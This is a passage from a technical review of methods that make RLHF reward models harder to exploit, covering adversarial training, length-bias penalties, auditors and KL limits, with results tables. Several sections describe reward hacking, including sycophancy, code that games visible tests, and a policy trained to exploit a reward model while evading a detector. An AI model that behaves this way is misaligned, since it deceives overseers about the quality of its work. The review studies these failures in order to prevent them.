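| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

On the other datasets, GoalRM was 0.8 points less accurate than the standard model and InfoRM was 0.5 points less accurate. These similar drops in accuracy did not predict the policy results, since the GoalRM policy gained 5.4 points and the InfoRM policy lost 33.2. The InfoRM run may have been poorly tuned, since a competing team carried it out. InfoRM did better in the same team's dialogue experiments, where the CausalRM policy beat the InfoRM policy by a smaller margin (45.5% wins to 16.9% losses) than it beat the standard one (54.8% to 12.1%), as judged by the language model Qwen3-Max.

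CausalRM raised both averages, but on pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems, it was 1.8 points less accurate than the standard model. Its policy still solved 56.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 50.1% for the standard model's policy. The CausalRM policy also trained on easier problems, where CausalRM was much more accurate, and this may explain the gain on MATH.

The standard reward models in these maths experiments gave longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias towards length. A method that assumes reward models prefer longer answers could have made the problem worse.

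### Pairs built from unrelated prompts

A developer can also change the data so that the shortcut stops predicting the labels. Liu and colleagues do this with answers borrowed from other prompts. They label an answer written for the prompt as better than any borrowed one, and they label two borrowed answers as a tie. If the prompt asks about sourdough, a plain answer about sourdough should therefore beat a long, neatly formatted answer about tax law. The tax law answer's length and formatting also should not give it an advantage over another irrelevant answer.

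The method can produce 14 extra examples for each original pair. The team sampled half of these and kept the ones on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the training set to 2.4 million examples. Their reward model reads both answers together and picks one, instead of scoring each separately.

| RewardBench section | Standard | With borrowed answers (RRM) |
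|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

Both measures improved overall. With DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. With best-of-64, it rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, while the average answer shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770. Win rates also rose without the correction for length, by 2.2 points with DPO and 5.4 points with best-of-64.

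RRM was trained on more than three times as many examples as the standard model, and the comparison doesn't include a standard model trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. The tied pairs contributed little, since the length-controlled win rate under DPO was still 51.7% without them.

Borrowed answers are off-topic and therefore easy to reject, so they teach a reward model little about subtle differences in quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* instead uses a language model to write pairs that differ in one relevant quality, such as factual accuracy, along with pairs labeled as ties that differ mainly in irrelevant qualities. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) likewise distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of irrelevant features, like RRM, from methods that strengthen the influence of relevant ones.

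### Penalising dependence on a named shortcut

Ideally, a reward model's score would stay the same if an answer's length changed and nothing else did. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this counterfactual invariance and notes that it is hard to train for directly, because it is difficult to write a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that is otherwise identical. The paper's method therefore penalises statistical dependence between the reward model's output and length. Independence is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. A model could score some answers too high for padding and others too low for detail, and its scores would still show no overall relationship with length.

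Li and colleagues warn that a constraint of this kind can push together the scores of answers that really differ in quality. Their alternative, DIR, trains a small classifier to guess which answer in a pair is longer from h, the difference between the two answers' hidden states. The penalty for a batch of B pairs is

(1/B) × Σᵢ [log q(bᵢ | hᵢ) − (1/B) × Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | hᵢ)]

where bᵢ records whether the preferred answer in pair i is longer and q is the classifier's probability. The penalty is large when the classifier does much better on the true label than on labels taken from the batch at random, and zero when h holds no information about length. The published loss has the opposite sign, presumably by misprint, since minimising it would make length easier to guess.

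DIR only reduced the correlation between score and length on *RM-Bench* from 0.53 to 0.47, but the policies trained with it still improved. After PPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 66.2 on nine standard tests with DIR, compared with 63.3 with Skywork's public reward model. Almost 90% of that gain came from three tests, on instruction-following, reading comprehension and trivia. A second starting policy gained 2.3 points. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, chose the DIR policy's answers over the baseline's 54.3% of the time, and the DIR policy's answers were 10% shorter. The correlation changed so little that removing length bias probably doesn't explain all of these improvements.

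In a second experiment, the team planted a bias towards formatting by marking a bold or list version of an answer as better than the plain version in about 2% of the training pairs. The standard reward model chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, while DIR chose them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time. DIR was less accurate than the standard model in the RewardBench section where the standard model was strongest (93.0% compared with 98.3%), but 6.5 to 8.7 points more accurate in the other three.

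### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) restricts the form of the reward instead of naming a shortcut. Its method, BNRM, describes each answer by a list of factors θ, none of them negative, and multiplies each factor by a weight Φ that is the same for all answers:

r(x, y) = Σ θₖ(x, y) × Φₖ

θ and Φ are random variables with a prior that favours values near zero. The training loss is the preference loss plus η times their KL divergence from that prior. Most factors should therefore be inactive for any one answer, and a factor that doesn't help consistently across the dataset should get almost no weight.

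With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter network, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.2% on familiar data and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. The correlation between score and length on the hard pairs of *RM-Bench* fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy rose by 6.5 points on easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, while the published averages imply a rise of only about 2.6 points on hard ones. If the model had mainly stopped relying on style, it would have improved more on the hard pairs than on the easy ones.

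The policy results are weaker evidence for BNRM than they appear. The paper reports averages of 75.0 for the policy trained with BNRM and 63.3 for the one trained with Skywork's reward model, but the second figure includes a ninth, much harder test that the first leaves out. On the same eight tests, the averages are 75.0 and 67.5, and reading comprehension and trivia account for most of the difference. When training started from the other policy, the averages were 62.3 with BNRM and 62.8 with Skywork's model. GPT-4.1 and two human experts preferred the BNRM policy, but they compared it only with models that hadn't been trained against either reward model, so we can't tell from their preferences whether BNRM trains better policies than a standard reward model.

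### Sorting the results

The table groups the comparisons that report both measures.

| Outcome | Method | Accuracy, standard → regularised | Policy, standard → regularised | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | ODIN | 70.1 → 69.2 | Better at equal length | GPT-4 and students |
| Trade-off | GoalRM, maths, other datasets | 83.0 → 82.2 | 83.1 → 88.5 | Answer key |
| Gain on both | InfoRM, original dialogue runs | 73.6 → 73.7 | 54.5% wins, 12.0% losses | GPT-4 |
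| Gain on both | RRM | 80.6 → 84.2 | 33.5 → 52.5 | GPT-4, length-controlled |
| Gain on both | CausalRM, maths, other datasets | 83.0 → 85.6 | 83.1 → 89.6 | Answer key |
| Gain on accuracy, mixed policies | BNRM, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 → 93.6 | 67.5 → 75.0 and 62.8 → 62.3 | Eight standard tests |
| Loss on both | InfoRM, maths rerun | 67.9 → 66.1 | 67.8 → 48.0 | Answer key |

The two trade-offs each lower accuracy by less than one point. Large losses like the 13 points in the worked example don't appear, perhaps because few test sets are so biased, or because developers choose settings that keep accuracy high. *ODIN*, for example, selected its reward models by validation accuracy, which tends to exclude models that lost more accuracy.

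### When length and format carry real quality

An answer may be longer because it contains a necessary step or a useful example. Miao and colleagues distinguish detail, which people value, from mere length, but a length penalty can't easily separate the two when they occur together. In the worked example, the length-blind model picked the better answer in only 48 of the 60 pairs where the better answer was longer, while the length-using model picked it in 57. If the longer answer were better in 80 of the 100 pairs, and length misled the annotators in only 5, the same success rates would give the length-using model 86% accuracy on corrected labels and the length-blind model 80%.

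Forcing the correlation with length to zero makes even a perfect judge less accurate. Suppose that true quality and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. The best score that is uncorrelated with length then has a correlation of √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 with quality. By the arcsine formula for accuracy, it ranks only 90% of random pairs correctly, compared with 100% for the perfect judge. Most of the errors would be long, good answers placed below shorter, slightly worse ones.

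There is some evidence that discouraging shortcuts such as length can hurt performance on maths. Li and colleagues also tried a crude length penalty, subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every token. The resulting Llama policy solved 76.0% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 84.6% for the policy trained with Skywork's reward model, probably because it left out working that it needed. With a second starting policy, the loss was only 1.0 point. RRM's 4-point loss on RewardBench's Reasoning section may have a similar cause, although Liu and colleagues suggest only that maths and code have fewer artifacts to remove.

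The evidence on formatting is harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues deleted the format-biased pairs from the training data, the reward model became neutral about bold text and lists, but its accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points in all four RewardBench sections. They conclude that simply deleting such pairs weakens what the model learns about quality. DIR was just as neutral about formatting, yet it beat the standard model in three of those sections, so losing the formatting bias can't explain the whole drop in accuracy.

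## What happens when a reward model is trained on adversarial responses?

In adversarial training, the developer searches for poor answers that the reward model scores too highly, trains the model to score them lower, and may then search again. Unlike ODIN and DIR, this method doesn't require the developer to name the shortcut in advance.

In the invented example of reward models A and B, A ranked all ordinary pairs correctly but scored rare, odd answers above everything else. Adversarial training targets such errors. On a benchmark with no odd answers, fixing them doesn't raise accuracy, but any damage to the ranking of ordinary answers lowers it. Accuracy could therefore fall while the reward model becomes safer to optimise against. In the published experiments, overall accuracy has risen slightly in some cases and fallen slightly in others.

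### Two ways to use an overscored answer

One option is to pair the adversarial response with an ordinary answer marked as preferred, and to train on the pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If the reward model scores the ordinary answer 1 and the adversarial one 3, the loss is 2.13 and the size of its gradient is 0.88. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points, the gradient is 0.05. An adversarial pair therefore has far more influence than a typical pair while the model ranks it incorrectly, so a small number of them can change the model.

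The other option is to damage an existing answer slightly and penalise the reward model if the damage raises the score. With y as the original answer, y′ as the damaged copy and w as the penalty's weight, the added term is

w × max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

The penalty is 0.36w if the score rises from 2.0 to 2.6 and zero if it falls from 2.0 to 1.4. The paraphrase penalty would be the same for both changes.

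Both options depend on the adversarial answer really being worse. This is a safe assumption for a damaged copy but less safe for a newly written answer. If the reward model was right to score the new answer highly, training on the extra pair teaches it a mistake.

### Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to look for adversarial answers, which the target reward model scores above average for the prompt but a second reward model scores very low. Adv-RM uses this disagreement between the two models in place of a human label.

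Disagreement between the two reward models is a good sign of poor quality only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the adversarial policy's answers. The method also can't find an answer that both reward models overrate.

Human annotators checked adversarial answers written to fool three public reward models. They preferred the answer that the reward model had scored lower in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs. Most of the automatic labels were therefore right, but for two of the models about a fifth were not clearly right. For one model, the language-model judge Llama 405B found that the reward model had erred in only 24% of pairs, compared with 83% for the annotators. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may also fool language-model judges.

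To repair a reward model, they added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original preference data and trained a new model from scratch. They repeated the process against the new model, and after two rounds the search for adversarial responses no longer succeeded. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

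The main benefit of Adv-RM was that training stayed stable for longer. In the gold-model experiment, the policy trained with an ordinary reward model peaked after about 50 steps. The policy trained with Adv-RM reached a slightly higher peak and showed little overoptimisation afterwards. On real preference data, the ordinary run peaked after about 80 steps, and the Adv-RM run stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as long as the ordinary run. RRM, the method that borrows answers from other prompts, was a strong competitor but less stable. It at least doubled the training set, so the amount of extra data can't explain Adv-RM's advantage.

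The peak rose only slightly, so Adv-RM offers little to a developer who can reliably identify the best checkpoint and is more useful to one who can't tell when quality has started to fall.

Training a reward model on adversarial responses takes about three times as much compute as standard training, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. The difference comes from two rounds, each of which requires training an adversarial policy (192 GPU-hours) and another reward model (32 GPU-hours).

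Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly overall:

| RewardBench section | Standard | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Safety | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Reasoning | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| Overall | 83.3 | 84.0 |

After adversarial training, the reward model got four fewer pairs right in Chat and two fewer in Safety, but 13 more in Chat Hard. These results show no trade-off between accuracy and policy quality. However, the team chose reward-model checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which tends to hide any accuracy lost to adversarial training.

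### A small loss of accuracy with REFORM

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, found lower reward model accuracy after training on adversarial responses. Their method, REFORM, looks for bad answers that the reward model scores high and good answers that it scores low. It starts from the 5% of training pairs that the model fits best, generates variants of their answers, and keeps those that the model misranks. The corrected pairs enlarge the training set by about 10%.

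The team tested REFORM on two datasets about helpfulness and safety, with 512 test pairs from each. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's HH data, a difference of about three pairs, and from 68.8% to 67.0% on PKU Beavertails, a difference of about nine. If the two Beavertails models disagreed on one pair in ten, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 percentage points, so the fall on that dataset could easily be chance.

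On Beavertails, Pathmanathan and Huang used the original and retrained reward models for best-of-16 selection, PPO and DPO, and had Gemini rate how harmful the answers were. The answers produced with REFORM's retrained models were slightly less harmful and about as readable. Their variety fell slightly on both measures under DPO, while the changes under PPO were small and mixed.

These results fit a trade-off, with lower accuracy but a better policy, though both differences are small. The PPO runs also stopped early, so the policies had less opportunity to exploit either reward model. A longer run would be a better test, because resistance to exploitation should matter more as optimisation continues.

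The retrained reward models were also more robust, on average, when the team made test answers wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. They did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. REFORM was more robust on average than RRM, although RRM used about seven times as much training data.

### Penalising damage that raises the score

Tamber and colleagues combine four kinds of adversarial training. Three use the penalty on damaged copies, made by adding random typos, replacing word fragments to raise the score, or inserting an unrelated sentence. The fourth slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word fragment inside the network, in the direction that most increases the preference loss, and trains the model on both the original and shifted versions.

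The table shows pairwise accuracy on human preference pairs and accuracy on RewardBench 2, both in per cent. Held-out loss is the preference loss, without the adversarial terms, on pairs set aside from the training datasets.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Human preferences | Average | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, standard | 65.3 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 0.184 |
| 3B, medium strength | 65.1 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 0.177 |
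| 3B, high strength | 64.4 | 61.4 | 62.9 | 0.182 |
| 8B, standard | 70.3 | 63.4 | 66.9 | 0.157 |
| 8B, medium strength | 71.4 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 0.154 |
| 8B, high strength | 70.3 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 0.158 |

Combined training lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 0.4 points at both strengths. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 0.9 points at medium strength and 0.2 points at high strength.

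The 3B model's drop in accuracy may be due to chance. The team also trained twelve 3B models, each with only one of the four methods, at one of three strengths. Six had lower average accuracy than the standard model, two had the same and four had higher. The averages ranged from 62.7 to 64.3 and did not change consistently with strength.

Held-out loss and accuracy can move in opposite directions because the loss also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model misranks one pair by 3 points and ranks another correctly by 0.1. Its accuracy is 50% and its average loss is 1.85. If further training shrinks the first error to 1 point but causes the model to misrank the second pair by 0.1, accuracy falls to zero while the average loss improves to 1.03, because shrinking the large error lowers the loss more than the new small error raises it.

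The two measures also use different data here. The held-out loss is computed on data from the same datasets as the training pairs, while the accuracies come from separate benchmarks, so an improvement in one may not carry over to the other.

### What the 3B model learned to resist

The team tested how easily automatic edits could make the reward model score a rejected answer above the preferred one, allowing hundreds of edits per answer. Combined training at medium strength reduced the attacks' success rate from 93.3% to 62.7% for typing errors and from 95.3% to 64.7% for replacements chosen to raise the score. For replacements chosen to read more naturally, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, although these attacks needed more edits than before.

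The third result is probably the most relevant to policy training, because a policy usually writes fluent text. A reward model that gives garbled text low scores is useful if the policy drifts towards such text, but it may still score well-written answers highly when they are wrong or padded.

A larger or more accurate reward model isn't necessarily harder to fool. Tamber and colleagues also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of strong public reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. In all four tests, the version with 8 billion parameters was easier to fool than the one with 3 billion.

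### The policies trained with the 8B reward models

To test the effect on policies, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the three 8B reward models, using two KL coefficients for each. They standardised each reward model's rewards using the starting policy's answers. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the trained policies' answers to 1,774 prompts from WildBench and Arena-Hard, judging each pair in both orders.

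| First policy's reward model | Second policy's reward model | KL coefficient | First wins | Ties | First loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength | Standard | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium strength | Standard | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High strength | Standard | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High strength | Standard | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| Medium strength | High strength | 0.01 | 45.6% | 11.0% | 43.4% |
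| Medium strength | High strength | 0.02 | 42.1% | 14.7% | 43.2% |

Policies trained with adversarially trained reward models beat those trained with standard reward models in all four comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. Medium and high strength did not differ significantly.

The gains are small. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rates are about 52% with the lower KL coefficient and 53% with the higher one. The judge's average preference was 0.07 to 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The significance tests cover variation across prompts but not across training runs, and a different random seed could easily shift a result of this size.

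All the verdicts also come from one judge. Its instructions listed style and structure among the criteria, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length, so a change in presentation could account for some of the preference. If the judge shares the standard reward model's weaknesses, the comparison would instead understate the gain. A second judge from another model family, or a sample of human verdicts, would help distinguish these possibilities.

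The high-strength model had a slightly worse held-out loss than the standard one (0.158 compared with 0.157), but the policy trained on it was better. Tamber and colleagues see this as a sign that robustness has benefits that static measures don't capture. That may be right, but the difference in loss is tiny and the high-strength model's average accuracy was slightly higher, so this is not a case of a less accurate reward model producing a better policy. The 3B reward models did lose accuracy, but the published verdicts cover only the 8B policies.

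The policies trained with adversarially trained reward models also moved less from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence per token. Less movement alone probably doesn't explain why they were better, because doubling the KL coefficient with the standard reward model reduced its policy's wins against the starting policy from 55.5% to 52.5%. The drop also suggests that the standard run had not gone far into overoptimisation, since restraining a badly overoptimised policy would normally improve it. The adversarially trained models seem to have guided training somewhat better throughout. The experiment doesn't show how they would perform in a run long enough for the standard policy to deteriorate.

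### Whether a repair lasts

A policy may find new errors after a developer has repaired the old ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared two ways of retraining a reward model. One was Adv-RM, and the other used answers from a policy they had trained to exploit the reward model while avoiding detection by a classifier called the Auditor.

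Their own method, ARA, leaves the reward model unchanged. The Auditor reads the reward model's hidden state for each answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is good rather than exploitative. The policy then trains on

r(x, y) × A^γ

where γ controls how strongly a low A reduces the reward. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

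| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Win rate in the sycophancy test | Code gaming | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 62.3% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 66.2% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| PPO, retrained on the exploiting policy's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 64.8% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with the Auditor (ARA) | 36.4% | 78.6 | 71.8% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

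Both retrained reward models greatly reduced sycophancy and code gaming, but the policies trained with them scored 6 to 9 points lower on helpfulness than the policy trained with the standard reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, they still had higher win rates against the starting policy than the standard model's policy did. Retraining on the exploiting policy's answers reduced exploitation more than Adv-RM in all nine combinations of task and language model, but the resulting policies had lower win rates and task scores in all nine. The main results don't include the reward models' pairwise accuracy, so they can't show whether accuracy would have predicted the lower win rates and task scores.

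ARA's advantage more likely comes from how its Auditor learns than from continuous checking, which is the explanation Beigi and colleagues give. The Auditor trains against an opponent that keeps adapting, and it uses information in the hidden states that the reward model's single score discards. Beigi and colleagues describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, but they also freeze the Auditor before the final policy training begins, so the policy trains against a fixed model in both cases.

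*HARVE* (2026) also uses the hidden states, but edits the reward model without retraining it. It finds directions in the hidden states that are associated with exploitation, using a small set of matched good and exploitative answers. It then removes the components along those directions from the scoring layer's weights, so that changes along them should affect the score less. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved general ability, with a small fraction of the work that a method like Adv-RM takes.

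Another approach is to keep updating the reward model during policy training, so that the policy's latest answers are the adversarial examples. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns a reward from 4,000 example answers by training a classifier to distinguish them from the policy's own. Updating the classifier helped mainly when it could use length, which gave the policy an obvious shortcut to exploit. In that case, a policy first fine-tuned on examples beat a standard instruction-tuned model in 85.8% of decided comparisons if the classifier kept learning, but in only 58.1% if it stayed frozen. Without length as a feature, the figures were 84.6% and 83.7%.

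*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses a similar contest to train models that check each step of a solution. A model trained only on a fixed set of errors is poorly prepared for unfamiliar or subtler ones.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that, with repeated updating, a policy and its evaluator can settle on shared errors. It recommends tying the updates to preferences from outside the loop. Adv-RM keeps the original preference pairs in every round, but reward models label all the new pairs. Having people check a sample of these labels each round would show whether the method is correcting the reward model's mistakes or adding new ones.

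## How do the strength of optimisation and limits on the policy change the result?

Policies trained with Adv-RM peaked only slightly higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model, but they kept their quality for much longer during training. Other regularisers that remove errors in how the reward model scores unusual answers may have a similar effect, because a policy only writes such answers once it has moved some way from its starting point. Whether the regulariser makes up for its loss of accuracy then depends on how strongly the developer optimises. Developers can also limit the policy, for instance with a KL penalty, and a good enough limit might make a regularised reward model unnecessary.

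### Gold reward and distance from the starting policy

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas to the rise and fall of the gold reward. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward R as the gain over the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

The constant α sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The coefficient of the KL penalty is a different constant, written β_KL from here on. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't describe the very beginning of training.

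Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000. It still fitted well when they tested it with n up to 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two constants, α and β, to different kinds of error. Random errors lower α. The paper attributes β mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores become unreliable. Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same α fitted reward models of every size.

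A regulariser could therefore lower α a little by making the reward model worse on ordinary answers, and lower β by making it more reliable on unusual ones. Pairwise accuracy measured on ordinary answers would then fall despite the improvement on unusual ones. However, benchmark accuracy is only a rough guide to α. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy on RewardBench but improved the answers chosen by best-of-64 sampling.

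### What later work confirmed and revised

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits the GPT-4 win rates in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so those data aren't enough to choose between the two.

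Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. The square-root law of Aouad and colleagues fills this gap. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward is at most

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that moves further than about log(pM) gains nothing more from the data and risks overoptimisation.

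The bound holds no matter how the developer fits the reward model, so in this setting a regulariser can bring the policy closer to the bound but not past it. However, the setting assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of every other. It therefore leaves out generalisation from one answer to another, which most regularisers are meant to improve.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the highest gold reward that each reached under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest network, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy,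 so the rule remains untested for PPO and similar methods.

### An invented example of two curves that cross

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a standard reward model has α = 1.0 and β = 0.10 under best-of-n, and its regularised version has α = 0.9 and β = 0.07.

| d | KL divergence | Point on the curves | Gold reward, standard | Gold reward, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.2 | Best-of-64 | 1.46 | 1.38 |
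| 3.3 | 11 | Curves cross | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 5.0 | 25 | Standard model peaks | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| 6.4 | 41 | Regularised model peaks | 2.30 | 2.89 |

The standard model leads until d is about 3.3, so it is still ahead at best-of-64. The regularised model has the higher peak, but with best-of-n it would overtake the standard model only at about 180,000 candidates per prompt, so a developer who uses best-of-n would not benefit from this regulariser in practice.

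The crossing point is at

d = (α_standard − α_regularised) / (β_standard − β_regularised)

and it is very sensitive to the size of the early loss. If the regularised model had α = 0.95 instead of 0.9, the curves would cross at d = 1.7, or about 43 candidates, and the regularised model would already lead at best-of-64. A developer can't guess such a point from pairwise accuracy and has to measure it.

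For best-of-n, measuring it requires no policy training. The developer samples a pool of N answers to each prompt, has a trusted judge rate them, and sorts them by the reward model's score. The expected quality of the best of n is then

Σ gᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where gᵢ is the judge's rating of the answer with the i-th lowest score, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One pool gives the whole curve up to n = N, and the developer can reuse it for the other reward model.

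For reinforcement learning, the developer has to train both policies and save checkpoints during training. The two curves cross where log d equals the same ratio of differences. If a regulariser changed only β, as a larger reward model did in Gao and colleagues' runs, the curves would cross at d = 1 and the regularised model would do better at every larger d. It might need more training steps to reach d = 1 if the penalty lowered its reward variance.

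Crossing points from best-of-n don't apply to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning can therefore move the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n can.

### What a KL penalty can and can't do

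With a KL penalty, the policy that maximises J(π) gives each answer the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(x, y) / β_KL)

where π₀(y) is the answer's starting probability. Suppose that a bad answer starts with a probability of one in a million, and that the reward model scores it 1 point above all the others, which have equal scores. With β_KL = 0.1, its probability rises to about 2%. If the error is 2 points, the probability rises to 99.8%. Doubling β_KL to 0.2 brings it back down to 2%, but it would hold back a rare answer that really was 2 points better by exactly the same amount.

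In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold reward whatever the penalty, although those trained with a penalty scored higher on the reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence but may require more training steps.

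If the penalty only determines where optimisation stops, it can't replace a better reward model. In the invented example, the best limit would stop the standard model's policy at its peak of 2.50, while the regularised model's policy could reach 2.89. But a developer who has to keep the policy close to its starting point for other reasons, say at d = 2, would do better with the standard model.

### Errors with heavy tails

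A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are large often enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered starting policies whose rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They proved that some policy then has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can have a high reward without being any better than the starting one.

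Suppose the policy shifts just enough probability onto answers scoring above t to raise its average score by 10 points.

| Threshold t | New share of such answers | KL divergence if the starting share is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL divergence if the starting share is e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with less and less KL divergence from the starting policy by producing answers that are more extreme but less frequent. The divergence stays near 10 with the light tail because the starting policy so rarely produces extreme answers.

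Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. With length bias, for example, an answer's length affects both its quality and the error in its score.

They found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overscore. The best example was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed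 errors but don't prove them, and later reward models may behave differently.

The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist, and training may never find them. Where heavy tails are a concern, bounding the reward rules out this failure, and the simplest way to do that is to cap the scores.

### Resetting the reference policy

A fixed KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, π₀, even when better answers lie further away. In a reference reset, the developer moves that point by replacing π₀ in the penalty with the current policy every few hundred steps.

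In theory, resetting the reference policy achieves nothing that a weaker penalty couldn't, because if training reaches the optimum each time, k rounds with coefficient β_KL end at the same policy as one round with β_KL/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a gold reward model in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and a coefficient of 0.3 had roughly the same training reward as a run without resets and a coefficient of 0.06, but its gold reward was clearly higher. Gradually lowering the coefficient during training also helped, but less than resets did.

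Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by the gold model, for three of four policies: from 62.2% to 78.1%, from 68.5% to 76.4% and from 54.1% to 70.2%. They left the strongest policy almost unchanged (82.5% and 82.0%). Resets need many more training steps because each round has to continue after the reward has levelled off.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to the shape of the reward around the policy. If a tiny change in the policy's weights would change the expected reward a lot, the policy may be climbing a narrow peak in the reward model's scores. During each round, the gradient of the expected reward shrank once the reward had levelled off, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers.

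Gradient regularisation aims for the same effect directly. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − γ × ‖∇J‖²

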